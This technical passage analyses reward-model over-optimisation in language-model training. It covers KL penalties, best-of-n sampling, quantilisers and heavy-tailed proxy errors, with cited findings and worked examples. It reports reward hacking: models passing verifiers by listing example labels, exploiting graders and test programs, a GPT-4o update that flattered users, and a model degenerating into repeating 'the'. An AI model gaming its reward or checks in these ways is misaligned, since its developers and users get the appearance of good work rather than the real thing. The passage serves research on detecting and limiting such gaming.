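An analyst who decides in advance which estimate to report uses no information about the errors and has no bias. One who always reports the largest of m independent, equally good normal estimates uses log m nats of information. For 1,000 estimates, the bound on the bias is 3.7 standard deviations, while the true bias in Smith and Winkler's setting is about 3.2. Russo and Zou also consider an analyst who picks at random from the m₀ largest estimates, for whom the bound is σ√(2 log(m/m₀)). This analyst is a quantiliser with q = m₀/m. For q = 1/16,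 the bound is 2.35 standard deviations and the true average is 1.97.

Russo and Zou call the quantity they limit "bad information usage", because it measures only what the choice reveals about the errors. A KL penalty is cruder because it penalises every departure from π₀, including sensible ones. But a designer who doesn't know the errors cannot calculate the mutual information between them and the choice. If the designer fixed π₀ without any knowledge of the errors, the average KL divergence is at least as large as this mutual information, so capping the divergence also caps the mutual information.

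### From proxy reward to true reward

The √KL bound also applies to the proxy error, U − V. If that error has a spread of σₑ under π₀, then

rise in V ≥ rise in U − σₑ√(2KL)

Suppose training raised the average proxy reward by 3 with a KL divergence of 2 nats, and σₑ is 0.5. True utility must then have risen by at least 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. A developer can measure the reward gain and the divergence, but σₑ depends on the responses that the reward model misjudges most, which may never appear in ordinary testing.

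Mroueh's results limit how much true reward can rise. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with spread σ under π₀, its rise is at most σ√(2KL), and no better training algorithm can beat this. For the true reward, Mroueh assumes that the proxy's overestimate grows as optimisation proceeds, and proves that

rise in V ≤ σ√(2 KL(π‖π₀)) − δ KL(π\*‖π₀)

Here δ is a positive number that measures how fast the overestimate grows, and π\* is the policy that the exponential rule would give if the reward were V. As the penalty weakens, both divergences increase. The first term grows with a square root and the second in direct proportion, so the ceiling can rise and then fall. Mroueh offers this as an explanation of the decline found in experiments. The explanation depends heavily on the assumption, though, since a proxy whose overestimate keeps growing must eventually become misleading.

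### Measuring over-optimisation

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

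They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is √KL, with the divergence in nats, the following curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
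- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The starting model scores zero, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different ones rather than deriving them from theory. The second cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

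Under the formulas, the gold reward in best-of-n sampling peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding ratio of KL divergences is e², or about 7.4. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses part of the gain, but one who goes much too far ends up with a lower gold reward than at the start.

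The original model's responses to one prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, show what over-optimisation looks like. Under a proxy with 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the curves closely, and the proxy's highest-scoring response of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

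Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and a gentler decline. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed almost the same for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the size increased. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than the smaller policy because it started with a higher one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

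Gao and colleagues link a to regressional Goodhart's law and b to extremal Goodhart's law. On this reading, b reflects responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. They also calculated the effect of covering the same distance in k rounds and training a new reward model for each. If a and b stayed the same, the final gold reward would be higher by b d log k.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. The paper varied the penalty in one set of reinforcement learning runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and set it to zero in all the others. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the training early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The paper cautions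 that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also discourages large steps away from the most recent policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty had some restraint.

The penalty is still useful, because stopping at the right distance is valuable, but they found no sign that it steers a policy towards better responses at the same distance. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling, about ten times as much according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training language models. If best-of-n sampling uses 10 nats, reinforcement learning would use about 100. That is enough to make a response certain even if π₀ would write it only once in 10⁴³ attempts, so the rare-event bound gives almost no protection at that distance.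 The policy avoids those responses only because the reward happens not to favour them.

The gold reward is itself only a model's score, and the curves show averages, so a very rare disaster would barely change them. People can also disagree with every score a developer tracks. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because it praised or agreed with nearly anything users told it. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The offline benchmarks and the tests with users looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt off.

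### Newer curves and theory

The reinforcement learning curve, d(a − b log d), also fits results from direct alignment algorithms, which adjust the policy from human comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describes how often GPT-4 preferred such a policy's responses, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Dropping the reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation, and correcting for response length did not prevent it either.

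Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the law. Suppose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the learner has M comparisons and the policy has a budget of K nats. They prove that

rise in V ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The part with K is the √KL bound. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than to choose the best of about 2pM normal draws.

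The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most 0.69 extra nats, or one bit. The ceiling also rises slowly with more data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, measuring the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. For proxies trained on error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M is strong, but log M fitted almost as well in several cases and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted responses the original model had already written, so they did not test the law by training a policy.

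The theory explains why gains stop, but not why the gold reward falls. The proofs that a policy can get close to the ceiling use an ideal proxy, equal to the best estimate of the true reward that the comparisons allow. Average proxy reward then equals average true reward, so further optimisation may not raise the average true reward but can't lower it. A decline requires the proxy to have errors that its training data don't justify.

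In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that cannot represent the true reward exactly, however much data it collects. They assume that the closest reward function available to it is within ζ of the true one for every action in every situation. They bound how far the learner falls short of the best policy under the KL penalty, and the bound includes a separate term for ζ.

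A simpler calculation shows why the penalty helps with errors of this kind. If U is within ζ of V everywhere, the exponential rule applied to U falls short of the best achievable penalised true score by at most βζ²/2. With β = 10 and ζ = 0.1, that is 0.05. A stronger penalty means a smaller β, which lowers this bound. But the algorithm that Hong and colleagues analyse requires ζ to be known in advance, and a single badly overrated response is enough to make ζ large. The theory therefore covers only proxies whose error is small on every response.

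### Rewards from automatic checks

To train models to reason, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic verifier, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. The score is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, but wrong responses can still pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. They often just listed the label of each example, and the verifier accepted this.

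In theory, a KL penalty works well with such a score. The exponential rule multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so it preserves their relative proportions under π₀. Suppose the original model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, passes by cheating 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. As the penalty weakens, the ideal policy approaches one that is correct 95 per cent of the time and cheats 5 per cent of the time. Without any penalty, a policy that always cheats scores as well as one that is always correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar case for the penalty, which selects one policy from the many that pass every time.

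This protection depends on how the policy diverges from the original model, not only on how far. The policy that cheats 5 per cent of the time has a divergence of 1.56 nats from the original, and so does another that cheats 49 per cent of the time.

Real training may not follow the ideal path either. Moya and colleagues analyse training without a KL penalty, in small steps that raise the pass rate. They find that the share of passing responses that cheat can grow when the changes that make correct responses more likely than failing ones also favour cheating. As cheating becomes more common, it has more influence on the next step.

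They also prove that no method relying only on the verifier can guarantee less cheating without reducing correct answers. Suppose two kinds of response both pass, one correct and the other cheating. The training record would look the same whichever kind was correct, so any adjustment that reduces cheating in one case reduces correct answers in the other. This applies to regularisation, including a KL penalty, because it uses only the policy and the verifier. They propose auditing some passing responses for true correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced cheating and increased the number of correct answers.

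### Whether reasoning models keep the penalty

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main practical tool against over-optimisation in training from human feedback. Published methods for training reasoning models differ on whether to include it. The company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose objective includes the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a widely copied successor to GRPO that omits the penalty.

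The main argument for dropping the penalty is that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains DAPO's choice this way, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports that critics consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) both follow DAPO. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero, citing recent practice. But *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still presents the penalised version as the standard objective.

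Some researchers keep the penalty but update π₀ during training. In the unusually long training runs of *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty kept the model's responses varied and the training stable. It was also meant to stop the model from overfitting to spurious rewards. The researchers believe the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that haven't yet learned from example responses. As training continued, however, the penalty began to outweigh the reward and progress slowed, so they periodically replaced π₀ with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for a model that gets more reward for shorter reasoning. Without the penalty, such a model may change too quickly, learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason.

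When π₀ moves during training, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from the original model. If distances measured by √KL add up, as Gao and colleagues assumed for repeated rounds of training, ten periods of 1 nat each could take a policy 100 nats from the original model. DAPO's remaining safeguard has the same weakness. It removes the incentive to make a token more than 1.28 times as likely as it was under the policy that generated the current batch of responses, but the next batch starts from the new policy. Ten such increases in a row would make the token about 12 times as likely.

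The reasons for dropping or moving the anchor mostly concern how fast and steadily a model learns. They are strongest when the verifier is nearly always right, because there is then little proxy error to exploit. But Lambert notes that models trained on tasks with automatic checks now exploit graders and test programs instead of solving the task. A method without a fixed π₀ sets no overall limit on how common this can become.

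## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without training the model, so the base distribution π₀ stays fixed. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Each answer therefore takes about n times as much computation. Gao and colleagues found that the method over-optimises a flawed reward model much as reinforcement learning does. But the number of draws limits how common any single response can become, much more strictly than the KL divergence implies.

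### The distribution of the returned response

Let F(a) be the probability that a draw from π₀ scores no higher than response a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than a with probability F(a)ⁿ, and they all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(a)ⁿ. If no other response has the same score as a, the difference is the probability that the method returns a:

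π(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

The courier has four equally likely routes, of which A is the fastest. The best of two draws is A with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, and B, C or D with probabilities 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

Best-of-n sampling can only return one of the n responses it draws from π₀, so the counting bound for a short random list applies. No response becomes more than n times as likely as it is under π₀, so the average hidden cost is at most n times its average under π₀. The same bounds hold for a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

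In the running example with n = 16, best-of-n sampling returns the faulty plan with probability 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁶, or about 1.55 per cent, so the expected loss is 15.5. Its average proxy score is lower than a quantiliser's with q = 1/16, because about 36 per cent of the time none of the 16 draws comes from the top sixteenth of the ranking.

If the proxy scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, the results are as follows.

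| n | KL divergence | Chance of the faulty plan | Average proxy utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 0.39% | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| 8 | 1.74 bits | 0.78% | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 1.55% | 94.2 | 78.6 |
| 64 | 4.58 bits | 6.1% | 98.5 | 37.9 |
| 1,024 | 8.50 bits | 63% | 99.9 | −532 |

True utility peaks at n = 9. Beyond that, each extra draw adds more hidden loss than proxy score.

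### Why the KL divergence understates the limit

The KL divergence is easiest to calculate when scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen. Let u be a response's percentile in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1. Under π₀, u is uniform. The best of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

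KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

Many papers treated this formula as exact, including Gao and colleagues' study. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is exact when scores vary continuously. With a finite number of responses, the true divergence is lower even if every response has a different score, though in the running example the difference at n = 16 is only about 0.00001 nats. The difference matters more for prompts with few plausible answers. For questions like "What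 is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose at around 20 draws.

A cap of 1.84 nats on the KL divergence would by itself allow an optimiser to choose the faulty plan about 36 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 359. That is 23 times the loss from best-of-16 sampling at the same divergence. The exponential rule reaches this worst case when the faulty plan's proxy score is far above all the others. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the faulty plan's lead makes no difference.

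With evenly spaced scores, the two methods give almost identical results. At the same divergence, the exponential rule also has an average proxy score of 94.2 and chooses the faulty plan about 1.65 per cent of the time. Best-of-n sampling therefore protects most when a reward model greatly overrates a few responses.

A developer could instead keep drawing until a response reaches a fixed score, which is one way to build a quantiliser. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n sampling makes better use of KL divergence than this threshold method. At 2.77 nats, the threshold method with q = 1/16 has an average proxy score of 96.9 in the running example, while best-of-n sampling with 42 draws averages 97.7. But the chance of the faulty plan is 4.0 per cent with best-of-n sampling and 1.6 per cent with the threshold method. The threshold method is therefore the better choice for a designer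 worried about rare disasters, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

### When n grows without limit

For any fixed n, best-of-n sampling limits both the density ratio and the KL divergence, but neither bound is useful if n can grow without limit. With a finite set of responses, as n grows, the method eventually returns the highest-scoring response almost every time. The density ratio then approaches one over that response's probability under π₀, and the KL divergence approaches the logarithm of that ratio. In the running example, the method then does no better than an unrestricted maximiser. If scores vary continuously, the density ratio and the KL divergence both grow without bound.

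Best-of-n sampling can only return responses that π₀ could have produced, but a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so this rules out very little. In practice, the method is limited by the number of samples it needs, which grows exponentially with the divergence from π₀.

Further draws may be unsafe even after the divergence has stopped rising. Beirami and colleagues calculated the divergence for a case with 200 possible responses, in which the three highest-scoring responses had probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The divergence levelled off, then rose again at around 1,000 draws and at around 100,000, as the rarer responses began to appear.

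### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n sampling also draws n responses, but it then picks among them at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βU). When β is zero, this is the same as a single draw from π₀. As β grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and R, then

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−βR)) )

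The fraction inside the logarithm is also an upper bound on the density ratio. A response's probability rises the most when it scores R and the other n − 1 draws score zero. The method then picks it with probability 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−βR)), and the chance that it appears among the n draws is at most n times its base probability.

As n grows, the fraction approaches e^(βR), so for a fixed β the density ratio stays limited however many responses the method draws. If the scores in the running example run from 0 to 1 and β is 3, the ratio is at most 9.2 with 16 draws and at most 20.1 with any number of draws, so the expected loss never exceeds 19.6.

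This protection reduces proxy utility. With evenly spaced scores, β = 3 and a very large n, the average score is 72 on the original scale and the expected loss is 3.1. Ordinary best-of-3 sampling has a higher average score, 75, and a lower expected loss, 2.9. Smoothing is a useful precaution if n might be too high, but in this example choosing a smaller n works better.

Aminian and colleagues also bound regret, which is how far the average true reward falls short of the best achievable. Their bound is the sum of three terms:

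- Proxy error: √ε_β × (√C_U + √C_V), where C_U and C_V are one over the base probability of the responses that score highest on the proxy and on the true reward. The quantity ε_β is an average squared error that gives more weight to large errors as β rises.
- Too few draws: this term shrinks towards zero as n grows.
- Smoothing: (log C_V)/β, which shrinks as β grows.

At β = 0, ε_β is the ordinary mean squared error. In ordinary best-of-n sampling, where β is infinite, it is the square of the largest error. A finite β can therefore reduce the first term by more than it adds to the third. But these terms belong to upper bounds, which may be far above the actual regrets. In the running example, the largest error is 1,000 and both C_U and C_V are 1,024, so the first term for ordinary best-of-n sampling is 1,000 × (32 + 32) = 64,000, even though no plan can lose more than about 1,000.

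A small test of the method used a language model with 1 billion parameters, two reward models, and another language model as the judge of true quality. With the weaker reward model, quality fell when n was large, and smoothing reduced the fall.

### Finding the best number of draws

If a developer can measure true reward on a sample of responses, choosing n becomes a calculation. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point beyond which further optimisation lowers the true reward the hacking threshold. They describe four possible curves as n increases:

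- The true reward keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls from the start.

The curve can have more than one turning point, although they claim to prove that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose a model has four responses with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.099 and 0.001, in ascending order of proxy score, and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The average true reward is 0.40 for one draw, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for 50 and 0.63 for 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Their claim does hold if the true reward rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases.

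Their method for choosing n, HedgeTune, starts from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u. Since the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, the same data can then predict the average true reward for every n. HedgeTune finds the n at which the slope of this prediction is zero:

∫ V(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here V(u) is the true reward at percentile u. A solution can be a minimum instead of a maximum. In the four-response example, one solution lies near the bottom of the dip, so a developer should check the whole curve. A rare, harmful response that is missing from the sample has no effect on the calculation.

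They also propose drawing a random number of responses, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. With uniform scores, this closely approximates the exponential rule, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average score. The hidden-cost guarantee still holds when n is replaced by the average number of draws, μ + 1.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. When 5 per cent of responses were affected, and for about 50 draws or more, soft best-of-n sampling with a tuned β yielded about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling.

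A more realistic test used a larger reward model as the true reward and small ones as proxies, with a quarter of the proxies' training labels wrong in some runs. When the curve had a peak, tuning n reached it, as did tuning β in soft best-of-n sampling. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was β = 0, which ignores the proxy. Both kinds of tuning used true rewards, so the experiments show how much a developer can gain by measuring the true reward, but not how to tune without measuring it.

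### Coverage and when best-of-n is optimal

More draws help only if the base model produces good responses often enough. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by comparing π₀ with some better policy, π\*. They use two measures of coverage, both of which are smaller when π₀ is closer to π\*:

- Average coverage, C, is the average of π\*/π₀ under π\*.
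- Uniform coverage, C∞, is the largest value of π\*/π₀ for any response.

Suppose π\* returns a particular response once in a thousand cases and π₀ returns it once in a million, but both return all other responses in the same relative proportions. Then C is about 2 and C∞ is 1,000.

Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error under π₀, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. Apart from constant factors, the average true reward of best-of-n sampling falls short of that of π\* by at most

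R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²)

once n is large enough. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, which falls as n grows. The second is the damage from proxy errors. It follows from the density ratio: if no response is more than n times as likely as before, the mean squared error is at most n times as large.

The best n balances the two terms, which makes the shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can't do better in general when only C is small. Another method can achieve a shortfall of √(Cε²), which is proportional to ε, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, the shortfall is about 0.046 for best-of-n sampling and 0.01 for the other method.

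If C∞ is small too, a well-chosen n makes best-of-n sampling nearly optimal. This happens when every answer is either right or wrong. If the base model is right 20 per cent of the time and π\* removes its wrong answers, every right answer becomes five times as likely, so C and C∞ are both 5. The developer still has to choose n well, because proxy errors do more damage as n grows.

Their alternative accepts a draw with a probability that rises linearly above a cut-off score, much more slowly than under the exponential rule. This amounts to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. A separate setting controls the penalty's strength, so drawing more responses doesn't weaken the guarantee.

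They compared the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n sampling with 8,192 draws and the weakest reward model lowered one base model's accuracy by 5.6 per cent. The alternative raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the alternative raised it by 12.4 per cent.

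Many of the differences were not statistically significant, as the theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers. The comparison also favours the alternative, because the penalty is tuned for each case while best-of-n sampling always uses an n of 8,192. It shows that the alternative is safer when the number of draws is excessive, but not that it beats best-of-n sampling with a well-tuned n.

### Comparing selection with changes to weights and prompts

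A developer can also optimise a model by updating its weights or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these methods with selection among samples. It is a framework paper with no new experiments on language models, but it includes an exact calculation with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
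|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The base distribution has an average true reward of 0.31.

The exponential rule represents weight updates because it can shift probability freely among the outputs. A more restricted rule represents prompt edits, because it can only shift probability towards one end of the list by a limited amount. Real prompts may behave quite differently.

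Under proxy A, best-of-n sampling reaches a true reward of 0.68 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as it selects output e more often. The exponential rule peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty in the calculation. The prompt rule still has a true reward of 0.60 at its full budget, because it can't concentrate entirely on e.

Under proxy B, the prompt rule's restrictions don't help. Its true reward falls to 0.04 at the full budget, although its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.63 bits. Output a is so common that making it less than twice as likely leaves almost no probability for other outputs. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward falls to 0.18 with two draws and approaches zero as n grows.

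Proxy B is also a counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' rule for predicting the shape of the curve. The rule is based on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score at each end of the ranking. For proxy B, true reward rises at the bottom and falls at the top, so the rule predicts that it will improve at first, but it falls from the first extra draw.

Distance from the base is therefore a poor guide to how badly a policy exploits a proxy. In another example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely under the base, and the proxy overrates only the second, by one unit. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.28 nats and an average overestimate of 0.15. Another, with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, has a divergence of 0.013 nats but an average overestimate of 0.40.

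A limit on prompt edits is weaker still, because it doesn't measure behaviour. One added line can change a model's behaviour completely, while a long addition may do almost nothing. A cap on each round of edits also lets changes accumulate over many rounds. Wahi cites a case from the author's earlier work in which a prompt edit raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the model more precise at identifying defects. People can read and reverse a prompt edit more easily than a change to a model's weights, but they still have to test what it does.

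Combining methods can also undo the protection from a small n. If a developer rewrites the prompt and then uses best-of-n sampling, the limit on the density ratio is relative to the model with the new prompt, not the original. Suppose the new prompt raises the chance of the faulty plan from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 64, a change that can have a KL divergence of only 0.04 bits. Best-of-16 sampling then returns the faulty plan about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 1.55 per cent under the original prompt.

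## Heavy-tailed proxy errors and chi-squared limits

The √KL bound covers only quantities whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied proxies with more frequent extreme values. It proved that a policy can then reach any average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in true utility. A limit on the chi-squared divergence rules out many of these policies, because this divergence squares the density ratio and so becomes large when a policy makes a very rare response fairly common.

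### Moving a little probability onto the tail

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the proxy score under π₀ exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, so its average is 1.5. We then choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities among scores on either side of t. Scores above t average 1.5t, so they now contribute 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the average, whatever t is.

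| Threshold t | Chance above t under π₀ | Chance above t under π | Average proxy score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10 | 16.3 | 1.06 nats | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 16.5 | 0.0024 nats | 10 million |

As t grows, the average score stays about the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. This is because the divergence is roughly 10/t × log(10t²), and the logarithm grows much more slowly than t. Replacing 10/t with 1,000/t would raise the average to about 1,500, and a high enough t would again make the divergence negligible.

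The same argument works for any heavy tail with a finite average. If π raises the probability that U exceeds t to c/t, the divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/Pr(U > t)). For a heavy tail and any positive a, log(1/Pr(U > t)) is less than a × t once t is large enough, which makes the bound less than a × c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

This doesn't work when the score has light tails. If the score exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the same construction needs about 10 nats to raise the average by 10, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce that. The minimum for any method is 7.6 nats. For a normal score with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 takes at least 50 nats.

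In the last row of the table, 9,999 of every 10,000 responses still come from the ordinary range, in the usual proportions. Unless the remaining response is extraordinarily good or bad, true utility therefore hardly changes, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

They also show that a language model can carry out the construction. The reward depends only on the finished text, so π can multiply the probability of every text that scores above t by the same factor. A model that picks each token with the matching conditional probability produces exactly this distribution.

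When the score is heavy-tailed, a penalty works no better than a cap. The best penalised score increases with the average of e^(βU) under π₀, which is infinite for every positive β. So however strong the penalty, for any policy there is another with a higher penalised score.

Training won't necessarily find a policy with almost no divergence and no gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, which leaves room for true utility to rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. Once the average proxy score is very high, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it further. The policy can stay near the target by giving up some quality in ordinary responses, which lowers its proxy score only slightly.

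They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model, using a reward model's score as the true utility. The proxy was that score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and the trainer adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of "the". By the end it was just repeating the word, and the proxy reward had passed 10⁹. Since the researchers built the heavy tail themselves, the experiment shows only that training can exploit one.

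Clipping the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. But clipping can create a new proxy error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Which results need independence

If the proxy score is U = V + X, where X is the error, the theorems differ in what they assume about the relation between X and V:

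- The construction above needs no independence. It requires only that U is heavy-tailed under π₀.
- The conclusion that true utility gains nothing as the divergence vanishes doesn't need independence either, but it assumes that V is light-tailed.
- A more hopeful theorem does need independence. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

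The exponential rule explains the third result. It multiplies a response's probability by e^(βU), which equals e^(βX) × e^(βV). If X and V are independent, the first factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V is distributed as if the developer had rewarded V itself with the same β. The shift in the error X adds to the divergence without changing V.

However, the theorem requires lighter tails than its wording suggests. Suppose the error X is exponential with mean 1 and the true utility V is normal with standard deviation 1. As β rises towards 1, the average error grows without limit, but average true utility rises only from 0 towards 1. For β ≥ 1, no optimal policy exists. The tails must therefore fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.

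### Selecting on a high proxy score

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post from May 2023, contains an earlier version of the argument without KL divergence. It models optimisation as selection for a high value of V plus an independent error. A technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, sets out when such selection fails and when it succeeds. Kwa and colleagues include both cases in their paper.

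Sampling from π₀ and keeping only responses that score at least t is the same as quantilising, with q equal to the chance that a response from π₀ scores that high. The results therefore describe how a quantiliser behaves as q shrinks to zero.

A good response, with V = 2, needs an error of only t − 2 to reach the threshold t, while an average one, with V = 0, needs an error of t. The table shows how many times as likely the good response is to pass as the average one.

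| Distribution of the error | Advantage at t = 10 | Advantage at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 80 million | 10⁸⁶ |

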